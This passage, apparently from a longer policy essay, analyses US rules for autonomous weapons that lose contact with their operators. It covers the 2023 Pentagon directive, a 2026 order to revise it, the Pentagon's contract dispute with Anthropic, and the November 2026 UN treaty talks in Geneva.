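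The 2023 text also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to these weapons. One principle calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive does not specify whether a person must have that ability throughout the flight or whether the weapon may switch itself off. If a person must have it, a weapon with no link fails the principle from takeoff. If the weapon may switch itself off, a timer and a geofence might be enough, but software that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier does not detect the error, so the weapon will keep going until the timer runs out.

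### Which weapons need senior approval

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

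Before development, reviewers check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they want a completed legal review and evidence from realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, though this helps only with later drones and cannot correct one already in flight.

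An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. For example, if officials approved a drone for hunting tanks in open desert, they would have to review it again before a unit could use it against lorries near a town. The directive gives no threshold for a substantial change, so it is unclear whether retraining the software on striped trucks would require a new review.

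Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The table applies the 2023 text to some examples.

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that can only finish an attack on a target its pilot chose | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Same drone with a mode that searches for new targets when the link fails | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Radar-hunting drone like the Harpy | Yes | Nobody selects the radar or supervises the attack |
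| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship against a mass of missiles | No | Local defence against equipment |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat | No | Exemption added in 2023 |
| Drone that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |

The old directive exempted supervised weapons only where people were present, so someone could physically shut down a gun that malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the 2023 text drops this condition for a gun on an uncrewed boat. It also does not restrict that gun to urgent or massed attacks, although it does restrict a gun on a crewed ship in this way.

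The supervisor of that gun may be far away and depend entirely on a link. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If an enemy jams the link and the gun keeps firing at whatever its software classifies as an attacking boat, nobody can stop it. No senior official will have reviewed the gun either, because the exemption depended on how the navy meant to use it. If the navy expected heavy jamming from the start, it would struggle to defend calling the gun supervised. The exemption also covers only attacks on equipment, but that includes a fishing boat with people aboard.

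The directive forbids commanders in the field to modify a weapon so that it works outside the exemptions from review, unless they have specific approval. This matters for drones because a software update could make one with terminal guidance search for new targets, without any visible change to the aircraft.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval. Human Rights Watch calls this a significant loophole, and a war in which jamming has grounded half an army's drones would look like urgent need. But the waiver covers only the review and the list of things the reviewers check, not the separate requirements for testing and for a design that allows human judgment. The 2012 text said that nobody could waive the legal review. The 2023 text omits this but requires legal reviews in another paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, so they still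 appear to be mandatory.

It is unclear how much effect the review has had. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. If no weapon has been reviewed, the rule may have deterred developers, the Pentagon may have been building few such weapons, or developers may have classed their weapons as exempt. The 2023 text makes it a little harder to exempt weapons quietly, because the Pentagon must now document each decision that a weapon does not need review.

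Human Rights Watch's more fundamental objection is that the directive bans nothing outright. A weapon that searches for people and attacks them without a link to an operator could be allowed if three officials approved it. The group also complains that the 2023 text removed several references to "control" and requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work, where the old text required measures to "ensure" it. Scharre agrees that this is a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test programme can guarantee how software will behave against an enemy trying to fool it.

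The new definition of an "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a strike that hit the right lorry and killed a family beside it could count. This weakens another of the group's complaints, that the definition covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended harm to civilians nearby.

### The order for a new directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one without publishing it, or it may be late. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best public guide to American policy.

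The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. It says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The new directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central phrase in the current policy, so it does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop it.

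It does require all the AI that these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines a controllable system as one whose operation and results people can monitor and correct "as needed". Applied to a single drone in flight, that would rule out a weapon with no link, because nobody can monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could instead apply the definition to the whole programme, with engineers studying the results of one day's launches and correcting the software before the next. The words "as needed" allow either reading. If the new directive adopts the looser one, a weapon that nobody can control after launch will count as controllable as long as engineers can correct the software for later launches.

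The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never become public. That would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the policy restores rules for lost links.

Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the Pentagon's revision of its directive before there was any text. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, he raised the concern that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing, or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. He described the existing directive as ensuring that weapons work as intended, have geographical limits and allow for termination.

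His worry about testing is well founded, because cutting tests is the easiest way for a rushed programme to save time. At ten trials a day, the 300 faultless trials needed to show an error rate below 1% take 30 working days for one set of conditions. Cutting the programme to six days leaves 60 trials, enough to show only a rate below about 5%. If the army then launches 1,000 drones, the test results are consistent with as many as about 50 errors, compared with about 10 after the full programme. An operator might catch some of the additional errors if the drone has a good link, but without a link the tests are the only safeguard.

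The argument for faster reviews also has some merit. Judging by how often Ukrainian developers retrain their software, a two-year review will approve software that is already out of date. Just Security argues for a middle position, updating the directive's definitions but keeping its basic structure.

The memorandum set its timetable two months after the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. Under the revised doctrine, Bloomberg reported, AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. The 2023 directive does not forbid this. But people cannot monitor a weapon that has lost its link, so an army that follows the doctrine under heavy jamming would have AI starting actions that nobody watches. How seriously the Pentagon takes monitoring will be clearer once the new directive shows whether it covers that case.

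### A new command, and what Congress could add

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for the whole military. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command is meant to fix a purchasing system that lags behind technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

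The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach an initial operating capability by October 1. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president can create one under existing law and then notify Congress, though the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

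In the Senate, the Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a similar command, with its own budget, career fields and authority over operational testing. An organisation that buys a drone, tests it and answers for how quickly it reaches the troops has a reason to accept limited testing. The 2023 directive partly counters this by requiring realistic testing however a weapon is procured, and by giving the three senior officials, who are outside the command, a veto. A new directive could weaken either safeguard.

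Senators have also drafted rules on human judgment for the Pentagon. At this stage, putting the rules in a statute matters more than their wording, because the deputy secretary can waive parts of a directive and the secretary can rewrite it, while a statutory requirement lasts until Congress changes it. Congress could restore the 2012 rule on lost communications with a sentence in the defence bill. But statutes are slow to amend, so a drafting mistake that, for example, banned a homing missile nobody objects to might take a long time to fix.

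### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude AI models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no person involved, but it did not claim that such weapons were always wrong.

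The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces may use a product they have bought. Even if the two sides had agreed about every weapon then in service, they could still have disagreed about who should set the limits.

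Both sides had a reasonable point. A general planning an operation does not want to find that a supplier's terms forbid it. But "any lawful purpose" permits a lot, since no American law specifically bans autonomous weapons and the directive that governs them was about to change. Anthropic was also better placed than most buyers to know how often its models make mistakes.

The administration then cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Puresource News, a little-known aggregator, reports that Anthropic filed two lawsuits and that the administration granted a waiver so that the National Security Agency could use the company's Mythos model. By October 1, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, C4ISRNET reported.

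NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's side of the argument general policy, without naming Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

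These terms stop the manufacturer from holding an off switch, but they still allow a commander to have a recall link. They remove one possible check on autonomous weapons, because a supplier that thinks its software is unfit for choosing targets can no longer stop the armed forces from using it that way once they have it.

The dispute has less to do with drones like the V2U than the headlines suggested. Large models such as Claude run in data centres, which a drone cannot reach once it has lost its link. The software that guides small drones today is much simpler and runs on board. A large model is more likely to affect such a drone before launch, for instance by suggesting where to send it and what it should look for.

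### Policies elsewhere

Other governments publish much less about what their weapons may do without a link, and their statements often allow more than they appear to.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a defence ministry policy paper, Britain opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. The lifecycle includes design, testing and planning, so a weapon that nobody can reach after launch could satisfy the policy if people had been careful enough beforehand. Britain does not want a binding treaty.

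China appears to define the weapons that concern it so narrowly that hardly any existing weapon qualifies. Its 2018 position paper for the CCW talks lists five features: the weapons are lethal, act without human intervention during the whole process, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and evolve beyond what people expect. The third feature fits a weapon without a link quite well, which makes China's position look stricter at first, but China appears to require all five together. A drone with frozen software and a 20-minute timer would fall outside the definition even if it chose every target itself, because it would not evolve and would eventually stop.

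Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It is also the country most likely to have used in combat a weapon that selects its own targets, if Bondar's reading of the V2U is right.

Ukraine has as much to gain as anyone from drones that resist jamming, yet it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Its drone operators increasingly assign tasks to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator while a person still decides whether to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine, another Ukrainian outlet. That matches what officials told Bondar. However, this is only what a country at war says it intends, and such intentions tend to be abandoned once the other side gains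 an advantage by not limiting itself in the same way.

### What the Red Cross and the experts proposed

The best-known proposal for a treaty came from the ICRC in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons with effects that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. It would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons, the duration, area and scale of their operation, and the situations in which armies can use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

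Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want much the same, and would use meaningful human control as the general test. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2021 it proposed a common code of conduct. Human Rights Watch says the proposal won little support.

The CCW's group of government experts has moved more slowly because it works by consensus. In 2023 its members agreed that, where necessary, states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are close to the ICRC's, but the phrase "where necessary" lets each state decide when to apply them, and the conclusions are not legally binding.

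In September 2026 the group met again to finish the elements of a possible instrument. RBC-Ukraine reported that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before an attack. This requirement was the most important sentence in the draft for weapons out of contact, because it would have allowed terminal guidance, where the pilot has checked the target before the link fails, but ruled out a drone that finds a new target afterwards.

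The deletion is easy to explain from the American side. A requirement to check each target conflicts with the Pentagon's view that judgment can come before launch, and a strict reading might also cover the Phalanx or a missile-defence battery. An exception for defence against incoming missiles would have solved the second problem, but the amended text dropped the check for every kind of target.

### The November 2026 review conference

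States had several routes to a treaty, but most wanted to use the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because the main military powers belong to it. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) cites a Guardian report that a group of 50 states, including Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany, called on October 22 for a firm mandate to negotiate. The newspaper also reported a plan for experts to meet three times in 2027, for 25 days in all, and produce a draft protocol by the end of the year. Bot Mutiny also gives the ICRC's count of more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those that opposed a timetable for a binding text.

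Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a procedural dispute over observers' rights that disrupted the first day of the conference. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately dragged out the discussions and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept. These accounts come from unnamed diplomats, probably from the states that lost.

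The talks ran overnight past their last scheduled day and ended just before 5 a.m. on November 21. The conference asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). There was no mandate for a binding treaty. The work is to continue until 2028, according to an Associated Press story relayed by LB.ua.

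The positions, as far as the press accounts establish them, were these:

| States | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding treaty within a year |
| More than 100 states | A new law on autonomous weapons |
| Ukraine, China, Iran | A new protocol, or at least openness to one |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | A non-binding agreement |
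| United States | No binding rules, and a text acceptable to all |
| Russia | No mandate for a binding treaty |

France and Germany are hard to place in the table because they joined the October call for negotiations but, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian, opposed a binding law in November. They may have wanted negotiations without committing to an outcome, or one of the reports may be imprecise.

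Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant step but admitted that it fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of starting treaty negotiations by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate sets no clear path to a binding agreement. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that states can agree on treaties in 15 months and rejected an American proposal to spend five years on the mandate.

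Both reactions are defensible. Before November the experts were discussing elements, and now they have an instruction to write an instrument, so something has changed. But states had already been discussing these weapons for 13 years, and the new mandate keeps the rule that produced the delay. All 128 parties have to accept a text. If each had a 99% chance of accepting it, independently of the others, the whole group would accept it only about 28% of the time. Real positions are not independent, but one determined objector is enough. The Guardian observes that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. (It did adopt a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions in 2003.)

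States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW. Supporters of the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, after the CCW had failed to satisfy them. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, could also start negotiations. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on the subject again in October 2026. However, a majority vote in the General Assembly cannot give the CCW a mandate.

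A treaty made outside the CCW would probably be stronger, but fewer of the relevant states would join. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban. Some supporters think such treaties influence even the states that stay out, by making a weapon disreputable. That seems less likely for a weapon that wins battles under jamming, especially if an enemy outside the treaty is using it.

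### What these rules would mean for a weapon out of contact

The conference did not decide what the instrument would contain, so the main proposals are the best guide to what it might require. The table compares two drones under heavy jamming. One can only finish an attack on a target its pilot has chosen, and the other searches for a new target after it loses the link.

| Possible requirement | Drone with terminal guidance | Drone that searches |
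|---|---|---|
| A person checks each target that AI identifies (deleted in September) | Can comply | Cannot comply |
| Limits on targets, time, area and scale (experts, 2023) | Complies easily | Can comply, if navigation and recognition work |
| No autonomous attacks on people (ICRC) | Probably not covered, since a person chose the target | Must attack only objects |
| People can intervene and switch it off in time (ICRC) | Probably not covered | Cannot comply without a link |
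| Senior approval (US directive) | Not needed | Needed, unless waived |

Only two of these measures would completely prevent a state from using the searching drone out of contact with its operator. One is the check on each target, which the experts have already removed. The other is the ability to intervene, which the United States has opposed for years when it is called "control". An instrument that all 128 parties can accept will therefore most likely rely on limits set before launch.

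Limits of that kind could still help if they were specific. A rule that "States should limit the duration of operation" would permit a ten-hour search. A rule that a weapon out of contact must disarm after 20 minutes, and may attack only air-defence radars or armoured vehicles, would exclude many dangerous missions while leaving most of the military benefit. States have not published any agreed text that precise. The same time limit may not suit both a sea mine, which may need to wait for weeks, and a quadcopter with a seven-minute battery.

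Another modest option would be to oblige states to fit a receiver to any weapon that searches for more than a few minutes, and to make the weapon carry out any recall order it receives. Jamming would often block the order, so the rule would not guarantee control. But it would cover weapons whose makers would otherwise leave out the receiver to save money, and it would still allow armies to attack under jamming.

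Any of these rules would be difficult to check. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but two physically identical drones may differ only in whether someone has switched on a search mode, and a software update can change that overnight. Investigators who recover a wreck can see whether it had a modem, as Ukrainian specialists did with the V2U, but they may be unable to read the time limit or the list of targets. A state that wanted to show it had followed the rules could record each mission's settings before launch and store a sealed copy, for example with a neutral body, to be opened after a disputed attack. Armies would resist handing over anything that revealed their plans, but a digital fingerprint of the file would keep its contents hidden and later prove that nobody had altered it.
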